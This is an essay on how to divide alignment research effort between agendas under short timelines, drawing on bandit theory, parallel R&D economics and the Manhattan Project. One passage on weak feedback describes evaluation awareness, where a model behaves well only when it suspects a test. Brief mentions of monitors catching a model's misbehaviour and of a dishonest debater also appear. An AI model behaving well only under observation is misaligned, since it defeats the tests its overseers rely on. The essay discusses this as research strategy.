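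This doesn't mean that alignment effort should be spread evenly. Bubeck and colleagues point out that their theorem describes what happens with many trials, and that with a small or moderate number, a strategy that favours the leading options can make better final choices than an even split. Alignment researchers will certainly not get thousands of trials. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a sensible middle course called Successive Rejects, which proceeds in phases and drops the option that looks worst after each one. All the effort eventually goes to one option, but only after the others have had a fair test.

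Paying for the end result also seems to make people explore more. In Ederer and Manso's 2013 experiment, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. They could keep adjusting their current strategy, or move to a different location and change the product. Some received a fixed wage, some half the profits from all 20 periods, and some half the profits from only the last 10. The last group, whose early failures didn't reduce their pay, explored more and were more likely to find a new strategy.

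Everyone had the same horizon of 20 periods, so the difference comes from how they were paid. But this is one laboratory study of a simple task, and a trial registry lists an attempt to repeat it, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, as ongoing.

### Which payoff describes alignment

Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of payoff with a medical trial and a cosmetic one. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, each wrong choice matters because the patients in the trial need to get well. A company testing skin cream formulas can try many bad ones, as long as the cream it finally sells is good.

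Much alignment research looks more like the skin cream. A failed experiment on a small, contained model wastes staff time and computing power, but nobody was relying on that model. Developers most need a good method when they train a dangerous system, and a discovery that arrives in time for that one training run delivers most of its benefit there. The argument for concentrating this kind of research therefore can't be that there is too little time to benefit from a discovery.

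Some alignment work is closer to the medical trial. If a company tried an unproven form of oversight on AI agents that were already writing most of its code, a failure could do immediate harm. The same agenda can therefore have either kind of payoff, depending on where people test it. This is a good reason to run early trials on contained models, but it has little to do with how many agendas are worth trying.

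The model Bubeck and colleagues use also covers an unknown deadline, because the signal to stop can arrive without warning. The player then always needs a usable choice ready, as in the "anytime" approach of Shah and colleagues.

Someone who favours concentrating might accept all this and reply that most untried agendas have long lead times. A new theory of agency might take ten years to affect how anyone trains a model, so trying it won't help if the deadline is two years away. I think this is their best reply, and it is correct about slow agendas. But some untried ideas, such as a new way to monitor a model's internal activity, might be ready within months, and some well-established agendas might not. Ranking agendas by lead time will therefore produce a different list from ranking them by how promising they look today.

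### When a trial can't settle the question

Both worked cases assume that one trial reveals whether the new option is good. No trial of an alignment agenda can currently do that, because researchers want to know how the agenda would perform on systems that don't exist yet.

Suppose that a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the new option is good or bad. It then passes 24% of the time because the option is good and 14% of the time by mistake. After a pass, the chance that the option is good is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, which is barely better than the favourite. Using the new option after a pass and the favourite after a fail is worth

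0.24 + 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.612.

| Accuracy of the trial | Value of trying first | Gain over the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.720 | 0.120 |
| 90% | 0.666 | 0.066 |
| 80% | 0.612 | 0.012 |
| Below about 78% | 0.600 | 0 |

A drop in accuracy from 100% to 80% removes nine-tenths of the gain. Below about 78%, the trial is worthless, since even a pass wouldn't justify switching. (If the trial delays the favourite at all, it needs to be more accurate still.)

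A pilot project is useful only if some result would change what people do next. People often defend small pilots on the grounds that they take few resources and teach something, but a weakly informative pilot of a long shot may have no result that would change their plans. This seems to me a more serious objection to exploring than the short horizon. For someone who wants to explore with two years left, one convincing test may be better than five suggestive ones.

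Repeating noisy trials helps identify the better option, but it can take many repetitions. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a bound that Bubeck and colleagues prove implies that if the true gap between two options is 0.5, 12 trials of each are enough to keep the chance of preferring the worse one below 5%. The same guarantee takes 75 trials of each for a gap of 0.2 and 300 for a gap of 0.1, although choosing the worse of two close options does less harm. The bound also assumes independent trials, but a hundred experiments on present-day models may all be misleading about superhuman ones in the same way.

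A good test of the *favourite* can be just as valuable. Read the 0.6 as the chance that the favourite works at all, and suppose that a perfect test could reveal this in time to switch. The favourite would pass 60% of the time, and after a fail the planner would turn to the new option, so the test would be worth

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

A perfect test of the leading agenda is worth exactly as much as a perfect test of its rival. Either way, the planner ends up with an agenda that works whenever at least one of the two does, provided that they don't tend to fail together. So trying to break the leading agenda can be as useful as trying out its rival, but only if someone could finish the rival in the time left.

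### Agendas that improve with work

Unlike a slot machine, a research agenda gets better as people work on it. "Rising" or "improving" bandits model this by making each option's payoff depend on how much effort has already gone into it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) lists choosing a research area as one use for such a model.

The model provides some of the best support for concentrating effort. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) restates a 2016 theorem that if effort never makes an option worse, a player who knows exactly how each option will develop should choose one at the start and stay with it. Effort on anything else would leave the chosen option less developed. The same reasoning applies when only the end result counts and the planner will use just one agenda.

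Nobody has that knowledge. Metelli and colleagues also prove that if an option's progress can speed up later, no strategy can reliably avoid losses that grow in proportion to the length of the game, so having more time doesn't solve the problem. A player who keeps working on a disappointing option may find that it never improves, but a player who abandons it may be giving up just before it would have become the best.

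*Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) includes a simple example. One option yields nothing until the player has spent half the available time on it, and a reward of 1 per turn after that. The others never yield anything. The player can't tell the good option from the bad ones until half the time has gone, and by then it is too late to start on it. Agent foundations might be like this. If so, a one-year trial that produced nothing useful would be very weak evidence against it, and funders would have to judge it mainly by the quality of its arguments.

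If each further month adds no more progress than the one before, a player can learn something from early progress, but the worst-case guarantees are still poor. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) reports that with k options, a strategy that makes no random choices can fall short of the best option by a factor that grows in proportion to k. Making some choices at random reduces this factor to roughly the square root of k. For the 24 agendas that the *Shallow Review* lists under a single problem, those factors would be around 24 and 5, ignoring constants.

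These figures describe the least favourable set of options a mathematician can construct, so they shouldn't be treated as predictions. Blum and colleagues show that an algorithm can do better if returns diminish strongly. But the figures still show that testing a long list of candidates takes a lot of effort. A funder with two years left might be able to give three agendas a fair trial, but would probably learn almost nothing by dividing the same effort among 24.

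In the version that seems closest to alignment, the options improve and the payoff comes only at the end. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2023) studies this version, assuming diminishing returns. It defines the best option as the one that would be furthest ahead if it had received the whole budget, and notes that which option is best can depend on the size of the budget.

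Suppose agenda A progresses quickly and then levels off, while agenda B progresses more slowly but eventually becomes worth more. After n months of work, A is worth 0.5 × (1 − e^(−n/6)) and B is worth 0.9 × (1 − e^(−n/30)).

| Months of work | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A is the better choice with one year left, the two are nearly equal with two years left, and B is better with three. Which agenda is most promising therefore depends on the deadline, even for a planner who has no interest in exploring. This supports the commenter under Brundage's post, who would scale up existing approaches with five years left and work on concepts with ten.

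The example also shows how early results can mislead. After six months of work on each, A is twice as far along as B, so a planner with 36 months in total might drop B. But a planner who spent the first six months on A and the remaining 30 on B would reach 0.57, compared with 0.50 from spending all 36 on A and 0.63 from spending all 36 on B.

Early results can be misleading, so Mussi and colleagues make two estimates of where each option will end up. The cautious estimate assumes no further progress, while the optimistic one assumes that the option will keep improving at its recent rate, which is the most that diminishing returns allow. The estimates converge as work continues. One of their algorithms always works next on the option with the highest optimistic estimate, after adding an allowance for noise.

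A research funder could borrow this idea by asking how fast each agenda is still improving, as well as how good it is now. But Mussi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably find the best option without enough time to test the options, and that it needs more time when the options are close or their progress levels off slowly. With a very short deadline, a planner may have to pick an agenda on prior judgement alone, because any trial long enough to be informative would use up the time left to act on the result.

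### AI agents that narrow their search

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, used AI systems that do research to test the idea of exploring first and concentrating later. In their system, PrimeScientist, one AI agent proposes research plans and another writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results. The plans form a tree, so the system can develop a plan, go back to an earlier one or start on a different branch. Both agents share a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

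The system chooses among branches at random, but it favours the ones that have scored well. The probability of choosing a branch is proportional to its value raised to the power α, where

α = 1 / (share of the budget that remains),

up to a maximum of 10. Suppose that one branch has a value of 0.6 and another has 0.3. With the whole budget left, α is 1 and the better branch gets chosen two-thirds of the time. With half left, α is 2 and the figure is 80%. It rises to 97% with a fifth of the budget left and to 99.9% with a tenth.

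Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three others on eight tasks. In four tasks, the agents had to rediscover known findings in AI research, and in the other four they had to make code run faster. The three other rules were "greedy", which always takes the highest-valued branch, "random", which ignores the values, and UCT, a standard rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried branches. In the second test, the researchers used a smaller AI model on six tasks and compared the changing α with fixed values of α.

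| Test | Rule | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, one run each | PrimeScientist | 0.598 |
| | Greedy | 0.563 |
| | UCT | 0.551 |
| | Random | 0.546 |
| Six tasks, two or three runs each | PrimeScientist | 0.537 |
| | α fixed at 10 (strongly concentrated) | 0.507 |
| | α fixed at 0 (random) | 0.502 |
| | α fixed at 3 | 0.452 |

The system that narrowed its search came first in both tests, as we would expect if exploring is most useful early on. But the evidence is thin, because in the eight-task test each rule had one run per task, and about two-thirds of PrimeScientist's lead over the greedy rule comes from two tasks.

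The six-task test had three runs per task for PrimeScientist and two for each fixed rule. On one coding task, the two runs with α fixed at 10 scored about 0.65 and 0.26. If the worse run had matched the better one, that rule's mean would have been 0.540, higher than PrimeScientist's. A moderate α of 3 also did worse than either extreme, which is odd because a moderate value should have done reasonably well if the balance between exploring and concentrating were driving the results. Chance therefore probably explains a good deal of the ranking.

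Yu and colleagues also compared the whole PrimeScientist system with AutoResearch, which puts every new attempt into the line of work it is already pursuing. This is close to pure concentration, although the two systems differ in other ways. On 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist had a mean reward of 0.774 against AutoResearch's 0.702, and used about half as many attempts. One task accounts for much of this lead, and without it the means are 0.753 and 0.727. On six coding tasks with three runs each, the rewards were practically identical, at 0.4363 and 0.4359. Exploring therefore didn't lower the mean reward on either set of tasks.

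PrimeScientist's goal was to achieve the best score it could before its budget ran out, so the payoff came at the end, as it probably does for much of alignment. But choosing among attempts was far easier than it is in alignment. A program scored each attempt soon after it finished, and the agents made ten or more attempts at most tasks and could keep the best one. Alignment researchers have no such score for how a method would perform on a superintelligent system, so they could try several agendas before the deadline and still not know which to use.

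## Running agendas side by side, and how far effort can be split

A gambler at a row of slot machines pulls one lever at a time, but a research field can work on several agendas at once. Suppose that three agendas each need two years of work and each have a 0.3 chance of success, independently of one another. (As before, the numbers in the worked examples are illustrations.) The chance that at least one succeeds is

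1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

One group needs six years to work through the three agendas in turn, while three groups working side by side need two years, at triple the annual cost. If the deadline is two years away, the chance of success is 0.3 working in turn and 0.657 working side by side.

Running the agendas side by side increases the total work by less than it increases the work per year. Researchers who try the agendas in turn can stop at the first success, so on average they do 2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = 4.38 years of work. Running them side by side always takes six years of work, which is 37% more.

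So a near deadline can be a reason for breadth. It leaves little time to benefit from what a trial teaches, as the bandit model implies, but it also leaves no time for a second attempt if the first one fails. The example does assume that the field has enough people to run all three agendas at full strength, and that developers can tell afterwards which one worked. If they have to adopt one of three finished methods and can't tell them apart, their chance is back to 0.3. (They avoid this problem if they can use all three methods in the same system without one spoiling another.)

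### The economics of parallel research

In the 1950s, when the US Air Force was developing new weapons without knowing which designs would work, economists at RAND studied whether to back one project or run several in parallel. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the advance sought is large, when there is considerable doubt about which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment seems to meet the first two conditions, but it meets the third only for agendas that people can test on small models.

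*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) works through a numerical example that Nelson later gave, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and $10 million. The prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to develop. Otherwise, development takes another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, then develop a good design if it finds one. Scherer adds the option of trying designs one at a time, abandoning a bad one after its prototype and moving on to the next.

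| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Chance of finishing within 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | 40% |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | 64% |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | 78% |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4m | 65.7 months | 40% |

Building two prototypes at once is faster than building one and also slightly cheaper on average, because the second $10 million often saves the Air Force from an expensive design. Trying designs one after another is cheapest but slowest. The last column, which follows from the same assumptions, applies if the aircraft would be useless after 40 months. In that case, trying up to three designs one after another is no better than trying one, while trying three at once nearly doubles the chance of success.

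How many lines are worth running depends on how likely each one is to succeed. RAND's economists concluded that extra trials add little beyond three or four, as Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. That is roughly right when each trial has a 30% chance, since the fourth raises the chance of at least one success by 10 percentage points and the eighth by only 2.5. Three or four is far too few when each trial is unlikely to succeed. Scherer calculated the most profitable number of trials when each had a 1% chance. For one size of payoff, it was 108 if all had to run in the same year, and the chance of at least one success was still only 66%. With two years, the best plan allowed for up to 174 trials, because an early success would make the second batch unnecessary, and the chance rose to 83%.

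If most alignment agendas are unlikely to succeed, that is a reason to back many of them. But each of Scherer's trials has a fixed cost and gets everything it needs, whereas dividing a fixed number of researchers among more agendas leaves fewer for each.

*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) lists three possible benefits of a parallel strategy: better information for choosing, options that stay open, and a hedge against an unsatisfactory result. But the information may come late. *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects* (Abernathy, 1971) analysed 21 real projects to find out how quickly managers learned which approach was best. Fairly slow learning explained their choices and results better than rapid learning did. If alignment is similar, a funder who plans to start with five agendas and drop three after a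 few months may not know which three to drop. With two years left, most of the benefit would have to come from the hedge against an unsatisfactory result.

### Two races against a deadline

The best-known case of parallel research is the Manhattan Project. An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235, which is hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which had to be made in nuclear reactors. In May 1942, the committee in charge could not tell which method of getting these materials was most promising, and it recommended pursuing all of them as fast as possible, as Gosling recounts in the official history. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, warned that anyone who discarded some methods then might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

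Even so, that autumn the committee considered putting all its money into the electromagnetic method for separating uranium, which Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had made the leading option. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Conant talked the committee out of it.

The Manhattan Project did cut back one line of work, the centrifuge. Many scientists had considered it the best hope, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, but by autumn 1942 an experimental machine was separating only 60% of what theory predicted, and parts kept failing. On 12 November, the project's leaders reduced the centrifuge to limited research and took three other methods straight to full scale without pilot plants, as Atomic Archive records. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, stopped the centrifuge work in January 1944. By then, Reed reports in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan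 Project*, pilot units had come close to the enrichment that theory predicted. Scherer notes that centrifuges later became the preferred method of low-income nations. The centrifuge was a good idea, but it would probably have been ready too late for the project.

The bomb designers at Los Alamos also had a favourite and a backup. The favourite was a "gun" that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. A small group worked on the backup, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. In April 1944, the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to fission spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, and by July it was clear that a plutonium gun would never work. None of the methods for enriching uranium was working well enough either. Lenfle describes the project at that point as having plutonium but no workable bomb design for it, and too little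 enriched uranium to use in the gun.

Two changes got the project out of this position. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. He had also suggested using thermal diffusion, which the project had passed over at the start, to enrich uranium slightly before it went through the other methods. By 1945, uranium went through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. A gun-type uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and a plutonium implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later.

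Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945:

| Line of work | What happened to it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Full scale from November 1942, later the middle stage | $512m |
| Electromagnetic separation | Full scale from November 1942, later the last stage | $478m |
| Thermal diffusion | Added in 1944 as the first stage | $16m |
| Plutonium reactors at Hanford | Full scale from November 1942 | $390m |
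| Los Alamos, including both bomb designs | Moved from gun to implosion in 1944 | $74m |
| Whole project | | $1,890m |

Some of this breadth was very cheap. Thermal diffusion took less than 1% of the money, and Los Alamos, with all its competing designs, took about 4%. Pursuing both uranium and plutonium was the expensive decision. The two routes produced bombs within about three weeks of each other, counting from the implosion test in July 1945, so either one alone might have met roughly the same date, though nobody could have known that in 1942.

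Lenfle mainly argues that economists had described parallel research too narrowly, as a race in which the manager eventually picks a winner. The project also moved people between lines of research, added a line late and combined rival methods into one process. The formula at the start of this section leaves out such combinations, because it counts a success only when at least one agenda works alone. The uranium methods could be combined because they all enriched uranium, though to different levels. Some alignment agendas can also be combined, since developers can monitor a model however they trained it. Others are rival ways of designing the whole system and probably can't be combined so easily.

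Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for COVID-19 vaccines, also faced a deadline. It chose candidates that used different mechanisms to stimulate an immune response, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US audit office, GAO. HSToday reported that the programme was spending more than $10 billion on six candidates. A typical vaccine takes about ten years or longer to develop, but two had emergency authorisation by February 2021, according to GAO, and three were listed in GAO's tracker when it ended that August. In December 2020, the makers of another candidate postponed it to late 2021 because it produced too weak an immune response in elderly people, according to an encyclopaedia article on *Operation Warp Speed*.

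A funder who had backed only that candidate would have lost about a year. But backing several vaccines helps more than the simple formula implies, because a second working vaccine provides more doses, whereas a second alignment method might add little if the first already worked.

These two cases are weak evidence about how to divide alignment effort. People tell both stories because the projects succeeded, and Nelson was already using the bomb project as his example in 1959. A fair comparison would include urgent projects that ran several lines and failed, and others that backed a single line and succeeded. Both projects also saved time in other ways. Groves built factories before the research behind them had finished, and vaccine developers overlapped trial phases, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from running several lines.

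The budgets matter even more. Lenfle says that the Manhattan Project had almost unlimited resources, but argues that this doesn't limit his findings, because it left managers free to try many strategies. That seems fair for the question of how to manage several lines of work once they exist. But we can learn little from the project about whether to have several lines when each new one takes people from the others. Allen's *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (1976) has the same problem. She describes nuclear reactor programmes in which having many designs kept one failure from disrupting the whole effort, and she advises against concentrating development on one project, but those programmes could also pay for many.

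### Twelve teams and two agendas

Suppose instead that there are 12 teams to divide between agendas A and B. With n teams, A has a chance of 0.4 × (1 − e^(−n/4)) of working by the deadline, and B has a chance of 0.3 × (1 − e^(−n/4)). A is better at every size, and on both agendas each extra team adds less than the one before. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the results are:

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
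|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.380 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.374 | 0.066 | 0.416 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.358 | 0.158 | 0.459 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.330 | 0.214 | 0.474 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.471 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.285 | 0.285 |

Putting all 12 teams on A, the better agenda, gives 0.380, and splitting them evenly between A and B gives 0.471. The best division is seven teams on A and five on B. When all 12 are on A, the twelfth team adds less than 0.006, whereas it would add about 0.042 by starting work on B. This supports the weak conclusion from the first section, that the planner should lean towards A, but the strong conclusion is badly wrong here.

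B would have to be far less promising before it deserved nothing. If everything else stays the same, it is worth giving B one team unless its ceiling falls from 0.3 to about 0.04, a tenth of A's. (The gain from splitting also shrinks if the two agendas tend to fail together.)

People sometimes defend splitting effort by comparing alignment to an investment portfolio. An interpretability researcher, commenting on a post that made the comparison, called it a mistake because investors diversify to reduce variation, even at the expense of a lower average return, while the aim in alignment is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. This is a good objection to the analogy, but the example doesn't depend on it, because splitting raises the probability of success itself.

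The even split does better because 12 teams are enough to get most of what is possible from A. Suppose each agenda needed three times as many teams to get as far, so that n/4 becomes n/12 in both formulas. The two options would then be almost equal, with 0.253 for putting all 12 teams on A and 0.257 for an even split. If the agendas needed ten times as many teams, concentrating would give 0.104 and splitting 0.095. The twelfth team on A would then add nearly as much as the first, so there would be no reason to send it to a worse agenda.

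The same commenter doubted that alignment had reached diminishing returns, given how small the field is compared with machine learning as a whole. If the leading agendas are not yet seeing diminishing returns, the numbers in the table overstate the benefit of splitting effort.

### When an unfinished agenda achieves nothing

Returns can also increase. The commenter thought that the first few people in a subfield probably make each other more productive, since doing research entirely alone is very hard. The commenter also raised a more serious possibility, that alignment work might reduce the risk only when it is fully mature, and that reaching maturity is very hard. Putting everything into one path could then be correct. The commenter didn't endorse this view, and concluded that a diverse portfolio was probably good because of what people would learn from it, though this was "definitely not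 obvious".

Suppose that either agenda achieves nothing with fewer than ten teams and has a 0.4 chance of working with ten or more. Putting twelve teams on one agenda then gives a 0.4 chance of success, while putting six on each gives no chance. This reverses the best decision, even if the teams, the deadline and the researchers' ability are all the same as before.

Even so, a threshold doesn't justify putting all 12 teams on one agenda. Ten are enough to reach it, so the other two should work on something else if they can be useful there. If only A has a threshold and B improves gradually, as in the first version, putting ten teams on A and two on B gives 0.471, compared with 0.4 for all 12 on A.

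A planner usually won't know whether returns are gradual or have thresholds, and a wrong guess loses much more in one case than in the other. With gradual returns on both agendas, a 7–5 split gives 0.474 and a 10–2 split gives 0.442. With thresholds on both, the 7–5 split gives 0 and the 10–2 split gives 0.4. The 10–2 split is therefore better on average if the chance that the thresholds exist is above about 7%, so a planner who thinks returns probably diminish can still be right to concentrate most of the effort.

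But this calculation depends on knowing that the threshold is ten. If it were six, an even split would be best and would give 0.64, and if it were 13, no split would achieve anything. So even if alignment only helps when it is mature, that isn't enough to justify concentrating effort. A funder would also need some idea of how much effort maturity takes, and whether the most promising agenda could reach it in time if everyone worked on it.

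The relation between effort and usefulness probably varies between agendas, and even within one. Suppose interpretability researchers aim to reverse-engineer a whole model to show that it contains no dangerous aims. An account of half the model wouldn't show this, because the aims might be in the other half. Debate might have a threshold too, if a protocol with one unfixed flaw lets a very capable dishonest debater win whenever it matters. By contrast, a set of monitors that catches half of a model's attempts to misbehave is already useful, and a better set is more useful. Several small groups could therefore each make some progress on monitors, but they might all fall short of complete reverse-engineering if they don't share their results.

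### Work that more people cannot speed up

There is reason to concentrate effort on an agenda if it needs a minimum number of teams, but not if it needs a minimum amount of calendar time, because adding people can't shorten that time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on theoretical alignment problems, has argued that alignment needs a lot of serial time, meaning time for work that must be done in sequence.

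His toy model supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that can all be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 split into four pieces that can also run alongside each other, but each takes 25 years, no matter who works on it. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. If something then brings AGI forward by two years, the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even if the other 900 person-years are complete.

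Soares was arguing against alignment research that also speeds up AI, but his model is also relevant to dividing effort. If the two parts can run at the same time, the programme can use 184 people for the first five years and only four after that. It takes 25 years whether it has 184 people or 1,000. Even if the serial part is the most important work in the field, adding a fifth person to it would not speed it up.

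Serial time is therefore a reason for a small group to start early and keep going. Once that group exists, everyone else does more good on other work. This extreme case of diminishing returns favours splitting effort.

Soares's rule of thumb is that work close to observing how current systems behave can be done in parallel, because many people can make observations at once, while theory tends to be serial. He gives the example of general relativity, which needed one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He adds that fields often advance when a generation trained on slightly wrong concepts finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of that, a few years won't be enough, however many people join.

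One commenter objected that all of these examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up greatly when a society puts enough people on it, as in wartime. Another answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to solve it. The Manhattan Project partly supports both sides. It sped up enormously with more people, but physicists had published the main facts about nuclear fission before it began.

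Another objection is that people may not need a full theory. Rough practical know-how might be enough for AI that isn't far beyond human ability. In that case, much of the necessary work could be done in parallel, such as testing, monitoring and small improvements to training. Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan consists mostly of this kind of work, as one would expect of a plan limited to what fits into the time available.

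The figures in the toy model are invented, and Soares doesn't claim to have measured the real ones. When a reader of another of his posts asked whether anyone had estimated how much of the work is serial, nobody in the discussion offered a figure. Still, if an agenda needs 25 years of sequential work and the deadline is two years away, concentrating on it is pointless, and so is giving it a tenth of the budget, unless the deadline might be much later.

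### Whether researchers add up

In that other post, Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many highly skilled people would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each new person capable of leading research set off in a new direction. He said that the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy barely speed one another up. Good assistants and support might make one of them twice as fast, but he had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction and had failed.

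If a leading researcher can use only enough help to double their speed, the favourite agenda will have all the help it can use long before most of the field has joined it, and moving another leading researcher onto it will achieve very little. Premise 4 of the argument for concentrating effort would then be false for this kind of work.

Soares thinks this also weakens the case for spreading effort across agendas. If every leader's programme would succeed, but only after 30 years, running twenty side by side would take as long as running one. He acknowledges that real programmes vary in length, so adding more should shorten the wait at least a little.

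Several people replied that this variation matters a lot. Suppose five years remain in each of three cases. In the first, every programme takes exactly 30 years. In the second, programmes take 30 years on average, but each has the same small chance of finishing at any moment. The third is like the second, with the same average, except that no programme can finish in under four years.

| Programmes | All take exactly 30 years | Lengths vary freely | Lengths vary, with a four-year minimum |
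|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

These are the chances that at least one programme finishes in time, if they are independent. Going from one programme to ten raises the chance from 15% to 81% when lengths vary freely. The four-year minimum removes much of the benefit but far from all of it. (All three cases are generous, since they assume that every programme would succeed eventually.)

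Another reply considered how *good* the best result would be. It reported a simulation of draws from a distribution in which a few results are far better than the rest, and the expected best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. This is true only for very uneven distributions. For a Pareto distribution, a standard model of such outcomes, the expected best of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/a), where a smaller a means that the top results are more extreme. With a = 1.1, ten times as many agendas give a best result about eight times as good. With a = 3, it is only about twice as good. A few research programmes may well matter far more than the rest, but there are too few finished alignment agendas to estimate a.

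One person who replied disagreed with spreading out, and thought that with AGI very close, researchers should stop trying to solve alignment separately and strengthen the existing approaches, while people with influence persuaded AI companies to use them. That makes sense if the main obstacle is getting a nearly finished method adopted. But if the favourite approach still lacks a central idea, Soares's experience suggests that assigning more leaders to it won't necessarily produce one.

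His evidence comes from a small group of unusually independent theorists, so it probably has little bearing on large experimental programmes. A team that tests monitors can divide the attacks it wants to try among 20 people without requiring them to share a vision. Such agendas can absorb much more effort before returns diminish.

### Who would lead the extra agendas

Ryan Kidd helps to run MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. His 2023 memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argues that short timelines are a reason to run more lines of work in parallel rather than concentrate effort, because the existing teams may not have enough serial time. He also wanted agendas that fail for different reasons, and thought that organisations should stay small, since one that outgrows its ability to manage research loses its focus.

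He thought the main obstacle was a shortage of "research leads", people who can take responsibility for an account of what might go wrong and how their research would help. Engineers and other contributors are easier to find or train. For example, he said Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had shrunk partly because it couldn't find or train enough research managers. MIRI, by contrast, hired five more people as soon as one new researcher arrived, despite a long hiring freeze.

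These are anecdotes from 2023, and Kidd's own programme exists partly to produce the leads he says are missing. Still, he and Soares agree that each agenda depends on a few people who can direct it, though they draw different conclusions from this. If they are right, the teams in the worked example are not all interchangeable, and a planner with money for 12 teams but leads for only three agendas can't usefully start ten agendas.

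Short timelines make this limit harder to raise. Kidd recommends mentoring and working alongside other researchers as the best ways to develop new leads, but a person who starts training now may not be ready to run an agenda before an early deadline. The field can add agendas over ten years as more people become able to lead them, but over two years it can run roughly as many as it already has people to direct, plus any that an experienced person could take up quickly.

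What those people are good at also matters. The interpretability researcher who doubted the portfolio analogy reported being much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried. Suppose six of the 12 teams specialise in A and six in B, and a team does half as much outside its speciality. Moving everyone to A then gives the equivalent of nine specialist teams and a chance of 0.358, compared with 0.471 if every team keeps to its speciality. The B specialists could retrain, but a short timeline leaves less time for that.

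## How well anyone can pick the most promising agenda

In the example with 12 teams, the planner knew that agenda A was better than agenda B. The people who divide real alignment effort have no such knowledge. They have opinions, some test results and the reputations of the researchers, and premise 3 of the argument for concentrating assumes that these are enough to recognise the best agenda.

People might rank the agendas wrongly, rank them correctly when none of them would work, or produce a ranking that is right for today's models but wrong for more capable ones. These problems call for different remedies. Asking more experts may correct a wrong ranking, but it won't help if all the agendas are inadequate, in which case the field would need new ideas or more time. If today's tests measure the wrong thing, running more of them could make everyone surer of the same mistake.

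### Why alignment gives weak feedback

Engineers usually find out whether a design works by building and using it. Alignment researchers can't yet do this for the systems that worry them most, and if a method failed there, they might not get a second try. So they test on the models they have and hope the results carry over. Results can fail to carry over even between tasks on the same model, as when Sparrow's good behaviour on factual questions didn't extend to poems.

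A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Neel Nanda (2025) draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in one of its Claude models in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team at Google DeepMind. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a poor training method can look like a good one.

Present-day results are still useful, because a method that fails on today's models will probably fail on stronger ones too, unless it relies on abilities that today's models lack. But a success is much weaker evidence than a failure, and people usually call an agenda promising because of its successes.

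### What a noisy choice loses

Suppose six agendas differ in merit, meaning how much each would reduce the risk if it got the effort. Merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge scores each agenda's merit with an error whose standard deviation is 2. (These numbers are again illustrative.) A perfect judge would pick the best agenda, which is on average 1.27 above the mean, while the noisy judge's pick is on average only 0.57 above it.

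To see why, note that merit contributes 1 to the variance of the scores and error contributes 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of √5. The top score out of six is therefore on average

1.27 × √5 = 2.83

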